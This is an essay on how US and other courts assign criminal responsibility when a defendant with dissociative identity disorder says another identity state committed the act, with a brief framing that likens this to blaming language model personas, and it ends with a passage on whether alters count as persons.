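# Criminal responsibility in dissociative identity disorder as a precedent for language model personas

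## Dissociative identity disorder and the law's conditions for blame

Dissociative identity disorder (DID) is a psychiatric diagnosis for people who have two or more distinct identity states, which clinicians call alters, and memory gaps beyond ordinary forgetting. Psychiatrists called it multiple personality disorder (MPD) until 1994, and older court cases use that name. DID complicates criminal law because a person may act while one alter is in control and later stand trial while another alter, who reports no knowledge of the act, is in control.

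In the Ohio case State v. Grimsley (1982), prosecutors charged Robin Grimsley with driving under the influence of alcohol. Her defence, as Behnke (1997) recounts in *Assessing the Criminal Responsibility of Individuals with Multiple Personality Disorder*, was that a secondary personality named Jennifer had been in control of her behaviour at the time. If so, a court could ask what Jennifer knew and chose to do, or what Robin knew and could have prevented. These questions may have different answers, but any punishment would fall on the body that Robin and Jennifer share.

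A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can be in a similar position. One model can display different characters, or personas, depending on the text it is given, and it may have no record of its earlier conversations. Someone may then blame a persona for something the model did under another persona or in another session, or question it about what happened. How far the human cases help depends on what DID is and what the law requires for blame.

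### The diagnosis and its vocabulary

The American criteria come from DSM-5-TR, the current version of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. Spiegel (2025) summarises them in the Merck Manual entry *Dissociative Identity Disorder*. The patient must have at least two personality states, with substantial discontinuity in the sense of self and of agency. The patient must also have memory gaps for everyday events, important personal information and traumatic events, and the symptoms must cause significant distress or impair social or working life. The clinician must rule out better explanations, such as another disorder (certain seizures, for example), alcohol intoxication, accepted religious or cultural practices and, in children, fantasy play.

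These criteria are stricter than the ones in force when the first cases reached the courts. The diagnosis entered the manual in 1980. *Multiple Personality Disorder* (Dinwiddie, North and Yutzy, 1993) reports that the edition in use in 1993 required only that two or more personalities or personality states exist within the person and that at least two of them recurrently take full control of behaviour. The 1994 edition changed the name and, as *Dissociative Identity Disorder* (Beahrs, 1994) notes, listed the inability to recall among the criteria. The World Health Organization's current classification, ICD-11, treats amnesia as typical of the disorder but does not require it. A court therefore cannot conclude from a diagnosis alone that the defendant cannot remember the act.

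The host is the alter that is usually in control or usually presents itself to others. A switch occurs when control passes from one alter to another. StatPearls (2024), a medical reference work, lists outward signs such as trance-like behaviour, blinking, eye-rolling and a change of posture, but many switches are hard to see. Spiegel distinguishes a possession form, in which an identity appears as an outside agent such as a spirit and is obvious to onlookers, from a more ordinary-looking form, in which the person may feel like an observer of her own speech and actions.

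Memory gaps are often one-way, so one alter may know what a second did while the second knows nothing of what the first did. Patients describe finding objects in a shopping bag that they cannot account for, or being somewhere with no idea how they got there. Co-consciousness is one alter's awareness of what another is thinking or doing while the other is in control. It matters to the law because an alter can know about an act without controlling it. A co-conscious host, for example, might watch an entire theft but say that she was not the one who committed it.

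Clinicians learn almost all of this from the patient's own report. Roepke, Priebe and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociative Identity Disorder and Partial Dissociative Identity Disorder*, point out that the patient's subjective experience is enough for every current diagnostic instrument, so no one else has to see a switch.

### Where the disorder comes from

Psychiatrists have argued for decades over the origin of alters. On the trauma account, children build a unified identity rather than being born with one, and severe or repeated mistreatment keeps apart memories, emotions and perceptions that would otherwise have blended. Spiegel, who takes this view, estimates that 70 to 100 per cent of patients have a history of chronic and severe childhood abuse or neglect. *Recent evidence-based developments in the treatment of DID* (Bachrach and Huntjens, 2025) describes an elaboration of this account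 called structural dissociation, which holds that the personality splits into "emotional" parts that keep the traumatic memories and "apparently normal" parts that manage daily life without them.

The sociocognitive account attributes dissociative identity disorder mainly to suggestion, therapy and culture. The patient is already unwell, often with unstable emotions and an uncertain sense of who she is, and wants an explanation. She gets the idea from films and websites that a person can be made up of several parts, and a therapist may reinforce it by treating her different moods as different identities. Bachrach and Huntjens stress that this account is consistent with patients suffering from real psychological complaints. On this account, patients have come to believe something mistaken about their own minds.

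The best evidence on the trauma side comes from comparisons with people who imitate the disorder. *Fact or Factitious* (Reinders, Willemsen and colleagues, 2012) compared 11 patients with 18 controls told to enact a neutral and a trauma-related identity state. While participants imagined scenes from autobiographical memory scripts, the patients' brain blood flow and bodily reactions differed from those of the imitators, including imitators who were highly prone to fantasy. *Overt and covert processing of self-relevance information in dissociative identity disorder* (Strouza, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 women with DID, 14 actors simulating it and 28 controls, half of whom had post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Participants saw words chosen for each of them. In one task they judged whether a word applied to them, and in the other they only had to spot a capital letter in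 it. The women with DID responded more slowly than either comparison group. Strouza and colleagues interpret the slower responses and raised activity in frontal and parietal brain regions as a sign that the patients were avoiding trauma-related material, and as support for the authenticity of their experience.

Fourteen patients is a small group, and some of the brain findings met only an exploratory statistical threshold. The experiments are evidence that patients are not pretending, but the sociocognitive account does not require pretending, so an actor following instructions for an experiment is a poor comparison for someone who has sincerely believed for years that she has several selves.

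Evidence from brain structure has been no more decisive. Reinders and Veltman (2020), in *Dissociative identity disorder*, cite a study of patients with PTSD and patients with DID in which those with more childhood trauma tended to have a smaller hippocampus, a region central to memory. They argue that patients are unlikely to be able to fake anatomy. However, Roepke and colleagues observe that in many studies every participant with DID also had PTSD or had recovered from it, which makes it hard to attribute a difference to one disorder or the other. Bachrach and Huntjens add that the researchers who claimed to have found a brain marker of dissociative amnesia measured the amnesia only by self-report.

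The sociocognitive side relies more on where and when cases appear. *A review of published research on adult dissociative identity disorder* (2013) found that most cases came from a small number of countries and clinicians, that almost no cases were documented outside treatment, and that people simulating DID in the laboratory were mostly indistinguishable from patients. Surveys put the prevalence at 1 to 1.5 per cent of the population, which would be about a million people in Germany. Yet Roepke and colleagues found only 381 cases with DID as the main diagnosis in the 2023 billing records of German psychiatric and psychosomatic departments, and none of those patients was under 15, although the disorder is supposed to begin in childhood. More recently, *Explanatory hypotheses of the ecology of new clinical presentations* documented self-diagnosed patients in adolescent psychiatry who can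 recite the diagnostic criteria by heart but have no amnesia and only weak dissociation.

Defenders of the trauma account attribute the low counts to misdiagnosis. Reinders and Veltman report that patients receive an average of four other diagnoses before the correct one, so hospital records would miss most of them. This is plausible for adults but does less to explain the near-absence of research on children. *Revisiting False-Positive and Imitated Dissociative Identity Disorder* warns that people who are confused about themselves may also imitate the disorder without meaning to deceive, by learning the symptoms online and then reporting them very convincingly.

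The two accounts have moved closer together. According to Bachrach and Huntjens, newer versions of both accept a mixture of causes, including genetic predisposition, family dysfunction and bad childhood experiences, and newer sociocognitive versions allow that patients may have suffered trauma but do not treat it as the direct cause. Most experiments have failed to confirm the amnesia between identities that patients describe, which currently favours the sceptics on a point that matters in court. On either account, though, a defendant may be sincere when she says that someone else did it. Her sincerity does not settle whether an alter is a person, which philosophers dispute, or whether she is to blame.

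### How rarely the question reaches a court

Few criminal cases involve DID, and they provide no evidence about most people with the diagnosis. Webermann and Brand (2017), in *Mental illness and violent behavior*, examined contact with the justice system over six months among 173 patients in treatment for dissociative disorders. Three per cent reported a criminal charge, 0.6 per cent had spent time in jail or prison, and none reported a conviction. Symptom severity did not reliably predict criminal behaviour.

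Some older case series reported much more violence, and two of them attributed a completed homicide to 19 per cent of patients. Those figures came from clinicians' accounts of their own patients' whole adult lives, which were not checked against criminal records. One of the two samples was entirely male. Some reports also did not separate violence towards other people from one alter's threats against another, which would be suicide if carried out. The 2017 figures are also limited, because they cover a short period and only people who were already in treatment, but they do not support the film stereotype of the murderous alter.

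### What a crime requires

Anglo-American criminal law aims to punish only people who deserve blame. Behnke divides a crime into two required elements, a bad act (*actus reus*) and a bad state of mind (*mens rea*). The act must be an exercise of the defendant's own agency, which is why lawyers speak of a voluntary act. The bad state of mind is usually an intention or some kind of knowledge, not a feeling of guilt.

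Courts look at the defendant's state of mind when she acted, so forgetting the act afterwards is no excuse. Beahrs cites U.S. v. Olvera (1954), in which the court called amnesia "a relatively neutral circumstance", useful only as a symptom that supports other evidence about the defendant's mind during the act. A man who committed an offence during an epileptic seizure might go free, but because of the epilepsy rather than the amnesia. A defendant with DID therefore cannot rely on amnesia alone. She has to show that something was wrong with the act or with the state of mind behind it, and the law offers two main defences for doing so.

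The insanity defence concerns the defendant's state of mind and has several versions. The oldest still in wide use is the M'Naghten rule, named after an English case of 1843. It excuses a defendant whose mental disorder kept him from knowing the nature and quality of his act or from knowing that it was wrong. Behnke's standard example is a floridly psychotic man who kills because he believes he is under life-threatening attack. He may know that he is killing someone, but he thinks he is acting in self-defence and so does not know that it is wrong.

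Many American jurisdictions now ask whether the defendant lacked "substantial capacity" to appreciate that the act was wrong, rather than whether he knew it was. This test is easier to satisfy because the incapacity need not be total, and because a defendant who can repeat that the law forbids killing may still fail to grasp what that means for what he is doing. Some jurisdictions add a control test, which excuses a person whose disorder left him without substantial capacity to conform his behaviour to the law, even if he understood that the act was wrong.

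The involuntariness defence concerns the act. The defendant claims that the bodily movement was not a product of their agency at all. Courts and legislatures have no formal standard for involuntariness and have instead built up a list of examples: sleepwalking, seizures, reflexes, and acts under hypnosis or posthypnotic suggestion. Judges often describe people in these conditions as "unconscious", even though a sleepwalker may open doors and climb stairs. Dissociation sometimes qualifies. Beahrs mentions two patients with PTSD who were charged with using excessive force in self-defence. Courts exonerated them on testimony that they may have gone into a dissociative "automatic pilot" when attacked and could not have formed the required intent at any level.

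In DID, an alter may plan an act, carry it out with skill and hide the evidence, and the defendant claims that someone else did all this. Dinwiddie and colleagues discuss several arguments that Lewis and Bard had proposed on behalf of such defendants. One is that the defendant was unconscious while the alter acted and should be treated like a sleepwalker. Another is that she had no control over her alters and cannot answer for what they do. Both arguments assume that the defendant is someone other than the alter who acted. Dinwiddie and colleagues reply that there is only one person, who has a memory problem. If so, the defendant can claim only amnesia, which does not excuse the act. Showing that the host was unconscious is also not enough to support the comparison with sleepwalking, because an ordinary sleepwalker has no second, wakeful personality that decided to walk.

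Behnke objects that neither defence clearly addresses the central feature of the disorder, a divided mind. The federal case of U.S. v. Denny-Shaffer (1993) illustrates the problem. Bridget Denny-Shaffer posed as a medical student, took an infant from a hospital nursery in New Mexico and travelled with him as far as Minnesota, presenting him to her family and a former boyfriend as her own child. Expert testimony suggested that two alters, Rina and Bridget, controlled her conduct, while others, among them Bird and Paul, neither took part nor knew. The experts could not settle what role the host, Gidget, had played. Under the insanity statute, the question was whether "the defendant" was able to appreciate the nature and wrongfulness of what she did, but the wording did not specify which of these personalities to assess. Applying the test to Rina, who helped to carry off the deception, suggests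 guilt. Bird could not appreciate the wrongfulness of a kidnapping Bird knew nothing about, and the evidence about Gidget was unclear.

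## The three tests courts have used to decide whose mind counts

American appeal courts have used three tests to decide which personality to assess. Under the alter-in-control test, responsibility depends on the mental state of the alter who was acting at the time. Under the host test, it depends on what the host knew and could appreciate. The each-alter test requires the court to examine the mental state of every alter separately. The leading decisions date from 1982 to 1993. The judges had little precedent to follow, because the most famous case had ended in an acquittal that set no rule for later courts.

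### The Milligan acquittal

In October 1977 police in Ohio arrested Billy Milligan, aged 22, for raping three women he had abducted near Ohio State University. The Lantern, the university's student newspaper, reports that two of the women identified him and that his fingerprint matched one from a victim's window. Milligan said an alter, not he, had committed the rapes. According to Time's *The Man with Ten Personalities*, the alter responsible was Adelena, a 19-year-old woman, while Billy, the core personality, had been "asleep" for most of the previous seven years. A&E recounts that Milligan blamed the accompanying robberies on another alter, Ragen. On 4 December 1978 he became the first defendant to win an insanity acquittal on the basis of multiple personality disorder.

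Farrell (2011), in *Dissociative Identity Disorder: Medicolegal Challenges*, attributes the ruling to Milligan's lack of an integrated personality. On that account, the division of his mind was enough to excuse him, regardless of what Adelena knew about the rapes or whether Billy could have prevented them. No later appeal court has excused a defendant on that ground alone.

Milligan spent about a decade in psychiatric hospitals after his acquittal. *Billy Milligan dies at 59; first to use multiple personality defense* (Associated Press, 2014) reports that he won his final release in August 1991, after doctors said therapy had fused his personalities into one. By then many people doubted the diagnosis. The Lantern reports that he produced new personalities at each hospital, and that doctors proved some were invented.

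Court TV's *Crazy or culpable?* (2023) describes public outrage at the Milligan verdict and says it made the defence harder for later defendants. The outrage may have influenced juries, but there is little sign of it in the appeal judgments. When an Ohio appeal court considered the same disorder four years after the verdict, its judges did not mention Milligan.

### The alter in control

In that Ohio case, Robin Grimsley was prosecuted for drunk driving. A breath test showed a blood alcohol level of 0.21 per cent, more than twice the level at which Ohio law presumed a driver was under the influence. Grimsley said that news of a lump in her breast had caused her to switch to Jennifer, another personality, who was impulsive and angry and had a drinking problem. When Jennifer was in control, Robin did not know what was happening, could not stop it and remembered very little of it afterwards.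 Psychiatric testimony supported this account, and the prosecution appears to have conceded it.

In *State v. Grimsley*, Black (1982), with two other appeal judges agreeing, held that drunk driving was a strict-liability offence, so the prosecution did not have to prove intention, knowledge or carelessness. It still had to prove a voluntary act, and Grimsley argued that there was none because Robin was not conscious of the driving and had no control over it.

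Black assumed for the sake of argument that the break between Robin and Jennifer was complete. The defence still failed, because nothing suggested that Jennifer had been unconscious or had acted involuntarily. He wrote that "there was only one person driving the car" and only one person was accused. It was "immaterial whether she was in one state of consciousness or another", so long as the personality then controlling her behaviour was conscious and acted of her own volition.

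Grimsley also argued that Robin could not be responsible for conduct she could barely recall, and pointed out that she could not answer questions about it when she testified. Black replied that this defense would also excuse every other defendant with blocked memories, and he did not believe the legislature had intended that.

Black dealt with her insanity defence much more briefly. Grimsley said that Robin had not been conscious that what Jennifer did was wrong and could not make Jennifer refrain. Black found that the evidence did not establish that she was insane "as Robin or as Jennifer or as both". He did not explain why the uncontradicted evidence about Robin was insufficient. He also did not have to choose whose sanity mattered, since in his view the defence failed whichever personality the court looked at.

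The court still reversed the conviction, because the trial judge had wrongly refused Grimsley a jury. Black discussed her responsibility only because a new trial was likely and the same arguments would probably come up again. Later accounts often overlook this. Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke, in *Criminal Law and Multiple Personality Disorder*, write that the court "held Grimsley responsible", which fits Black's reasoning but could lead a reader to think the conviction stood.

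Courts soon applied the same reasoning to more serious crimes. In the summer of 1981, Phyllis Sharon Kirkland robbed two banks in Georgia, wearing a dark wig and large sunglasses and carrying a 9mm pistol. Police caught her a few miles from the second bank with the money and her two small children in the car. She confessed calmly and showed the sheriff where she had thrown away her disguise. Undisputed psychiatric evidence attributed the robberies to a second personality, "Bad Sharon". The diagnosis was psychogenic fugue, but the doctors found this so hard to distinguish from multiple personality disorder that the Georgia Court of Appeals treated the two as the same for legal purposes in *Kirkland v. State* (1983).

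The Georgia judges found only one earlier decision on the question, Grimsley, though Farrell's list includes another, the 1980 Oregon murder case State v. Darnall. They adopted Black's passage about one person and one state of consciousness, and refused to "parcel criminal accountability out among the various inhabitants of the mind". If Kirkland was not insane when she robbed the banks, it did not matter that she had other personalities, or even moods, in which she would not have robbed them.

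However, Kirkland had pleaded insanity, and the passage from Grimsley was about whether an act was voluntary. Brachtenbach (1993) noticed the mismatch in *State v. Wheaton*, a Washington Supreme Court decision. A person can be conscious and act on purpose while a delusion prevents her from knowing that the act is wrong, so finding that an alter acted voluntarily does not establish that the alter was sane. The Georgia court went on to ask about sanity at the time of the act, which makes its conclusion easier to defend than its use of Grimsley. But it gave no separate reason for ignoring the other personalities when the defence was insanity.

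In 1991 William Kirby, a used-car dealer, asked the same court to reconsider its earlier decision. Over about 18 months he had defrauded customers and investors of nearly $300,000, partly by selling cars that their owners had left with him and keeping the money. His psychiatrist described a "good" personality called Bill, who felt guilty about the fraud, and a "bad" one called Kirby, who had committed it and who probably knew right from wrong but did not care. Kirby's lawyer argued that research on multiple personality had made the earlier decision obsolete. In *Kirby v. State*, Sognier (1991) answered that the lawyer had shown only that the disorder was more widely recognised, which was no reason to excuse people who had it. The court affirmed the ten-year sentence and the verdict of guilty but mentally ill, which convicts a defendant while recording the illness.

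The alter-in-control test can also help a defendant. Schultheis (1996), in *State v. Jones*, cites the New Jersey case of State v. Moore (1988), in which experts described the alter who committed the crime as psychotic and delusional. The appeal court reversed Moore's conviction because the trial judge had not told the jury about diminished capacity, the defence that a mental disorder kept the defendant from having the state of mind the crime requires. Most defendants with DID instead claim that the alter who acted was lucid and that the rest of them was absent, and the test gives no weight to that absence.

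### Examining every alter

The each-alter test comes from one sentence in the Hawaii Supreme Court's *State v. Rodrigues* (1984). A grand jury had indicted Rodrigo Rodrigues on three counts of sodomy and one of rape, all against young girls. The trial judge acquitted him by reason of insanity without sending the case to a jury, and the state appealed.

Six experts had examined Rodrigues, and Hayashi, who wrote the court's opinion, remarked that few of them agreed about anything. One found a single personality and diagnosed paedophilia. Four found two personalities and attributed the crimes to the second, but disagreed on whether this alter could control himself. The sixth treated Rodrigues for about 600 hours and concluded that he had three personalities: Rod, the normal waking state; David, a mediator; and Lucifer, who had first appeared when Rodrigues was three, had committed the crimes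 and did not care whether they were wrong.

Hayashi reasoned that each personality might or might not be responsible for its acts, so "each one must be examined" under Hawaii's insanity test, which covered both the ability to appreciate that conduct was wrong and the ability to control it. The court reversed the acquittal and left sanity to a jury. The jurors could accept one expert's view of what Rodrigues understood and another's of what he could control, and so reach a conclusion none of the experts had proposed.

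The court did not say what verdict should follow if the jury found one alter sane and another insane. Examining the other alters changes nothing if one guilty alter is enough to convict, but if one innocent alter is enough to acquit, most defendants with DID would go free, which is close to the rule the legal scholar Elyn Saks later proposed. Hayashi's opinion does not clearly support either reading. Brachtenbach pointed out that it first requires assessing every personality and later treats the sanity of the one "which performed the acts" as the issue. The court's own summary of the case likewise makes responsibility depend on the personality in control.

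These passages may be consistent if the each-alter sentence is read as a response to the disputed evidence. The experts could not agree on how many alters there were or which of them had attacked the girls, so a jury would have to consider all of them before it could identify the one who acted. On this reading, Rodrigues applies the alter-in-control test when nobody is sure which alter was in control. Commentators have usually read the sentence literally, as a separate test, but no one has shown how a court could reach a verdict with it.

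### The host's state of mind

The host test, which comes from Bridget Denny-Shaffer's kidnapping case, is the only one that has given a defendant with a lucid, purposeful alter a good prospect of acquittal on appeal. The details in *U.S. v. Denny-Shaffer* (Holloway, 1993) suggest considerable planning. Denny-Shaffer was a labour and delivery nurse at a New Mexico hospital, and before she left she told her supervisor that she had had a baby with a former boyfriend in Texas. On 10 May 1991 she walked out of a different hospital, in Las Cruces, with an infant hidden under her arm.

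That evening she arrived at the former boyfriend's house, and he thought she looked pregnant. The next day he came home to find her in bed with the baby. There was blood on the sheets and a human placenta in a bag, and she asked him to bury the placenta in the front yard. He did not want to resume the relationship, and after a few days she left for Minnesota. The supervisor became suspicious during a phone call and contacted the police. When officers stopped her car in Albuquerque on 23 May, she told her teenage daughter to hide the baby under a pillow.

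The expert evidence did not settle what role the host, Gidget, had played. The defence expert also conceded that she did not know whether Rina and Bridget, the alters apparently in control, had known that taking a baby was wrong. The trial judge found that concession decisive. The defendant had to prove insanity, and there was no evidence that the controlling alters were insane, so the judge refused to let the jury consider the defence. With nothing left to argue, her lawyers gave up the jury trial. The judge found her guilty and sentenced her to 63 months in prison.

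The federal appeal court reversed the conviction. The court found it unreasonable to consider only the alters who knew about the crime and ignore evidence that the host did not. It held that "the defendant" in the insanity statute could mean the "host or dominant personality". A jury could find that the host, Gidget, was neither in control nor aware of what was happening, and therefore could not appreciate that it was wrong.

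The gap in the defence's evidence defeated the insanity defence under the alter-in-control test but did not matter under the host test. The court held only that Denny-Shaffer had produced enough evidence for a jury to decide, and it sent the case back. It did not find that she was insane, or even that Gidget had been unaware of the kidnapping. It also left open how to treat a host who knew part of the plan, or innocent alters who were not the host, such as Bird and Paul.

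In the same year, the Washington Supreme Court declined to choose a test. Dea Wheaton had taken cash from an open till in a saloon, shoved an employee and pulled a telephone out of the wall. The parties agreed that an alter, Cassie, had been in control and that Dea, the host, had not been conscious. A psychiatrist, Phillip Lindsay, described two ways to assess her. His "specific alter" approach was the alter-in-control test. Under his "global" approach, which he preferred, a defendant would be insane whenever the host was neither in control nor co-conscious. The trial court chose the specific-alter approach and convicted her.

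Brachtenbach found the record too thin to support a rule for future cases, and the conviction stood. Lindsay had testified by telephone and knew of no state or published article that had adopted his approach. The other expert, the psychologist Gregg Gagliardi, considered Cassie sane but refused to give an opinion on Dea, because "there is simply no scientifically acceptable way to assess" alters who were not co-conscious during a crime. Brachtenbach added that criminal responsibility is a legal question that doctors cannot settle, and that there might well be more than two approaches.

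Gagliardi's refusal points to a practical weakness in the host test. A court can examine Cassie using witnesses, the stolen cash and what she did when the employee resisted, but almost its only evidence about Dea is her later report that she was absent. Lindsay concluded directly from Dea's absence that she had not known the nature and quality of the act. That is true in a sense, but it is also true of anyone else who was absent. Dea's lack of knowledge counts as insanity only if the court already treats her as the defendant and Cassie as someone else.

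### The tests applied to one assault

The three tests are easier to compare using an example from Hindley (1994), *United States v. Denny-Shaffer and Multiple Personality Disorder*. An imaginary man has two alters, Abe and Bob. Abe is gentle and is the host, meaning that he is in control most of the time. Bob is aggressive and abusive. Bob knows about Abe, but Abe does not know about Bob and notices only that he has blackouts and comes round in strange circumstances. Suppose Bob beats a stranger in a bar, knowing that it is wrong and able to stop, and Abe comes round an hour later with bruised hands.

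| Test | Whose mind the court examines | What it finds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alter-in-control (Grimsley, Kirkland, Kirby) | Bob's | Bob was conscious, acted on purpose and knew that the beating was wrong | Guilty |
| Each-alter (Rodrigues) | Bob's and Abe's, separately | Bob was sane; Abe knew nothing of the beating and could not prevent it | Unsettled, because the court gave no rule for alters who differ |
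| Host (Denny-Shaffer) | Abe's | Abe could not appreciate the wrongfulness of a beating he was unaware of | A jury may find him not guilty by reason of insanity |

If Bob had attacked because of a delusion that the stranger was about to kill him, the man could also be excused under the alter-in-control test. If Abe had thrown the punches, he would be guilty under both the alter-in-control test and the host test. The hardest variation is one where Abe is co-conscious and watches the beating but cannot stop it. Denny-Shaffer offers little help here, because the appeal court was considering a host who might have been both unaware and out of control. Where the law considers only whether the defendant appreciated that the act was wrong, Abe's awareness would count against him even though he could not stop the beating.

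The host test also depends on a stable host. Abe is the host because he is currently in control most of the time, so if Bob gradually took over more of the week, the same beating could lead to a different verdict. In Milligan's case, Billy was supposedly the core personality but had been asleep for years. In State v. Jones, the defendant's husband estimated that her main personality was out only about 30 to 40 per cent of the time during the period of the crime. In cases like these, the original personality and the dominant one may be different alters, and it is unclear which of them a court should examine as the "host or dominant personality".

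### Behnke's objection

Behnke argues that all three tests wrongly treat a personality as a person. A court that does this has to ask whose mental state matters, and he believes that question has no principled answer. If Gidget and Rina are both people, a court has no more reason to examine one than the other, and its choice between the host test and the alter-in-control test is largely a matter of chance.

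Behnke's solution is to stop asking about alters, because only people act, are conscious or unconscious, and commit crimes. He regards alters as mental states of one person, parts of her mind that split off or never joined the rest. The court should therefore examine the person's mental state at the time of the act. In Denny-Shaffer's case, it would ask whether she was insane, or acted involuntarily, while she was in the states she calls Rina and Bridget. A delusion that the baby was in immediate danger could excuse her, but the existence of other states in which she knew nothing of the kidnapping could not. Behnke thinks her planning, her efforts to avoid the police and the length of her journey count against insanity.

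In most cases this leads to the same verdict as the alter-in-control test. Behnke could have written the sentence about "only one person driving the car", but he rejects the next step in Black's opinion, which examines Jennifer's consciousness and volition as though they belonged to her and not to Grimsley. The change of wording has a practical purpose, because Robin can protest that she is being punished for what someone else did if the court has convicted Jennifer, but there is no other person to make that protest if it has convicted Grimsley.

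Behnke's proposal is less simple when several alters are active together. Rina and Bridget may both have controlled the kidnapping, while Gidget may have been aware of some of it. A court that asks what Denny-Shaffer appreciated at the time still has to decide whether awareness in any of these states is enough, so the proposal doesn't avoid the original question. It also depends on his premise that alters are not persons. Saks agrees that the existing tests are inconsistent but concludes that the law should treat every alter like a person.

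Behnke also reports a practical defence of the host test by the lawyer Sabra Owens. She argues that the test recognises the defendant's disorder, gives courts a predictable rule and serves the public, because defendants receive treatment and return to the community safe and healthy. The public benefit depends on the treatment succeeding, and her other two points give no reason why the host's innocence should count for more than any other alter's.

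### How the defence has fared since

Neither courts nor commentators have settled on one test. Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke concluded in 2001 that no test dominated American law, though Grimsley and Denny-Shaffer had been the most influential. The uncertainty has seldom helped defendants. Of the seven cases Farrell lists from 1978 to 2000, only Milligan's ended in a ruling for the defence. In the last two, the courts refused to admit the expert evidence.

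A list like this probably overstates how often the defence fails, because it draws heavily on appeals. Prosecutors usually cannot appeal against an acquittal, so a successful defence may leave no published opinion. Insanity defences of every kind are also rare. Court TV cites a study of seven states in which fewer than 1 per cent of defendants raised one, and about 28 per cent of those succeeded.

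Washington courts still have no clear rule. Cheryl Jones was convicted of sexually touching her three-year-old foster daughter. The trial judge accepted that an alter called Cat had done it knowingly and that the prosecution had not shown that Jones, in her main personality, knew what Cat was doing. Jones relied on Denny-Shaffer, but Schultheis upheld the conviction on appeal. He called the federal decision "directly contrary" to Wheaton, which overstates the conflict because the Wheaton court had refused to adopt any test. His better reason was that Jones's expert evidence had the same defects as Wheaton's.

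Without a rule, jurors have to resolve the problem themselves. At the 2003 trial of William Greene, who blamed an alter called Tyrone for his crimes, experts disagreed for weeks about whether he had the disorder. HeraldNet's *Man's life sentence upheld* reports that Greene lost an appeal in which his lawyer argued that the judge should have told the jurors how the insanity defence applies to such a condition. The prosecutor replied that the ordinary instructions were enough and that the main issue was who had been in control.

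New Zealand courts have faced the problem too. The District Court ruled on a case of this kind in R v Hamblyn (1997), and the Court of Appeal affirmed its decision. New Zealand's insanity rule descends from M'Naghten and has the same gap as the American versions. It refers to the offender's understanding and does not mention that an offender might have more than one.

The most prominent recent case is that of Letecia Stauch, who killed her 11-year-old stepson, Gannon, in Colorado in 2020 and left his body in a suitcase under a bridge in Florida. At her trial in 2023 she pleaded insanity based on DID. Her expert, the psychiatrist Dorothy Lewis, described a harsh and angry alter called Maria and said she had wondered whether Maria was the part of Stauch that killed the boy. Lewis also testified that Stauch's brain had been in an altered state and that Stauch could not have stopped herself.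 This testimony went further than claiming that the host was absent, because it could have supported an insanity defence even under the alter-in-control test.

The jury rejected the defence after deliberating for nearly eight hours, and the judge, Gregory Werner, sentenced Stauch to life in prison without parole (Slevin, 2023). Juries do not give reasons, so nobody can tell whether the jurors doubted the diagnosis or believed it and still held her responsible. Werner did explain his own view, saying that Letecia never came out after the murder and wondered, "Gee, why am I carrying a body around in my luggage?", according to Fox News. She had instead taken deliberate steps to hide what had happened.

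Werner looked for the bewilderment that a host with no memory of a killing should show. Its absence does not rule out DID, because a co-conscious host would not be surprised either. But a host who was aware of the killing and helped to conceal it would gain little from the host test, so evidence of a cover-up hurts the defence whether or not the defendant had DID.

On 2 April 2026 the Colorado Court of Appeals reversed the conviction, for reasons unrelated to DID. According to Colorado Lawyer's *People v. Stauch* (2026), the court held that the trial judge should have dismissed a juror whose son-in-law worked as a deputy district attorney. The Colorado Sun (2026) reports that one appeal judge agreed this was an error but thought Stauch had given up her right to a new trial because her lawyers could have removed the juror themselves and did not. Denver7's *Letecia Stauch case* reports that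 prosecutors planned to ask the Colorado Supreme Court to review the decision and were prepared to try her again if necessary.

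## Whether an alter is a person

If Robin Grimsley and Jennifer are two people, Robin has a complete answer to the charge of drunk driving, because someone else was driving. She would not need to prove insanity or show that the driving was involuntary. *Establishing Personal Identity in Cases of DID* (Matthews, 2003) points out that every conviction presupposes that the defendant and the offender are the same person. Identity alone does not prove guilt, because the offender may have been insane. But a defendant who is a different person is innocent of that crime, although she may be guilty of something else if she knowingly let it happen.

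### Four accounts of what an alter is

Some philosophers believe that alters are separate persons in the same sense that two strangers are. Matthews calls this the multiple persons thesis. Its supporters argue that each alter seems to control the body independently, has her own character and often knows nothing of the others. According to *Was Jekyll Hyde?* (Olson 2003), Kathleen Wilkes and Jennifer Radden hold that some real patients contain more than one thinking being. A larger group, including Carol Rovane and Sydney Shoemaker, holds that two people would share a body if the split between them were deep enough, whether or not any patient's split is that deep.

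Matthews also lists Elyn Saks as a supporter, but her position, as Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke describe it, is more cautious. She concludes that alters may be separate persons and perhaps should count as such in criminal law, but she designed her argument to work even if they are not.

On a second account, alters are personlike centres of consciousness. In his 1991 book *First Person Plural*, Stephen Braude describes several such centres within one patient, each with its own point of view. Matthews nevertheless counts him as a defender of the single person thesis, that each patient is one person. Saks thinks this account can still help a defendant, because something that closely resembles a person may deserve the same protection from the criminal law as a person.

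Behnke, Sinnott-Armstrong and Matthews regard alters as parts or states of one divided person. American psychiatrists moved towards this view when they renamed the disorder in 1994. According to the Norwegian article *Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde tre forklaringsmodeller* (2004), they were unhappy with the word "personality" because it could suggest that one body really contains several persons. The new name refers to a disturbed experience of one's own identity. The change of name cannot settle whether alters are persons, but it means that a diagnosis of DID is not evidence for the multiple persons thesis.

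Finally, an alter may be an imagined figure whom the patient sincerely believes to be real. This is the natural reading of the sociocognitive account, which holds that patients learn from therapists and popular culture to explain their distress in terms of several selves. On this view, Robin drove the car while believing she was Jennifer. Matthews comes close to this view when he describes patients in an alter state as "globally deceived about who they are".

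Doubts about the diagnosis are often mistaken for this view. The New York Review of Books dates multiple personality disorder to 1973, when Flora Rheta Schreiber published *Sybil*, the first book to tie the condition firmly to child abuse. Corbett Thigpen and Hervey Cleckley, the psychiatrists who wrote *The Three Faces of Eve* about their own patient, were alarmed by the number of diagnoses that followed their book. Intropsych's *multiple personality* quotes them as saying in 1984 that, among tens of thousands of patients, they had seen only one undeniable case besides Eve. They questioned how many people have the disorder, but they still believed that Eve had it, and their figures do not show what an alter is in someone who has one.

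### Dennett's six conditions

The simplest argument that alters are persons starts from six conditions of personhood that the philosopher Daniel Dennett discussed in 1976. Under these conditions, a person is rational, has beliefs and desires, is an object of moral concern, can act morally in return, uses language, and is conscious in some special way, such as being self-conscious. Saks argues that some alters meet all six conditions, and Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke agree that Robin and Jennifer do. Both talk, make choices and are aware of themselves, and each has a right not to be hurt and a duty not to lie.

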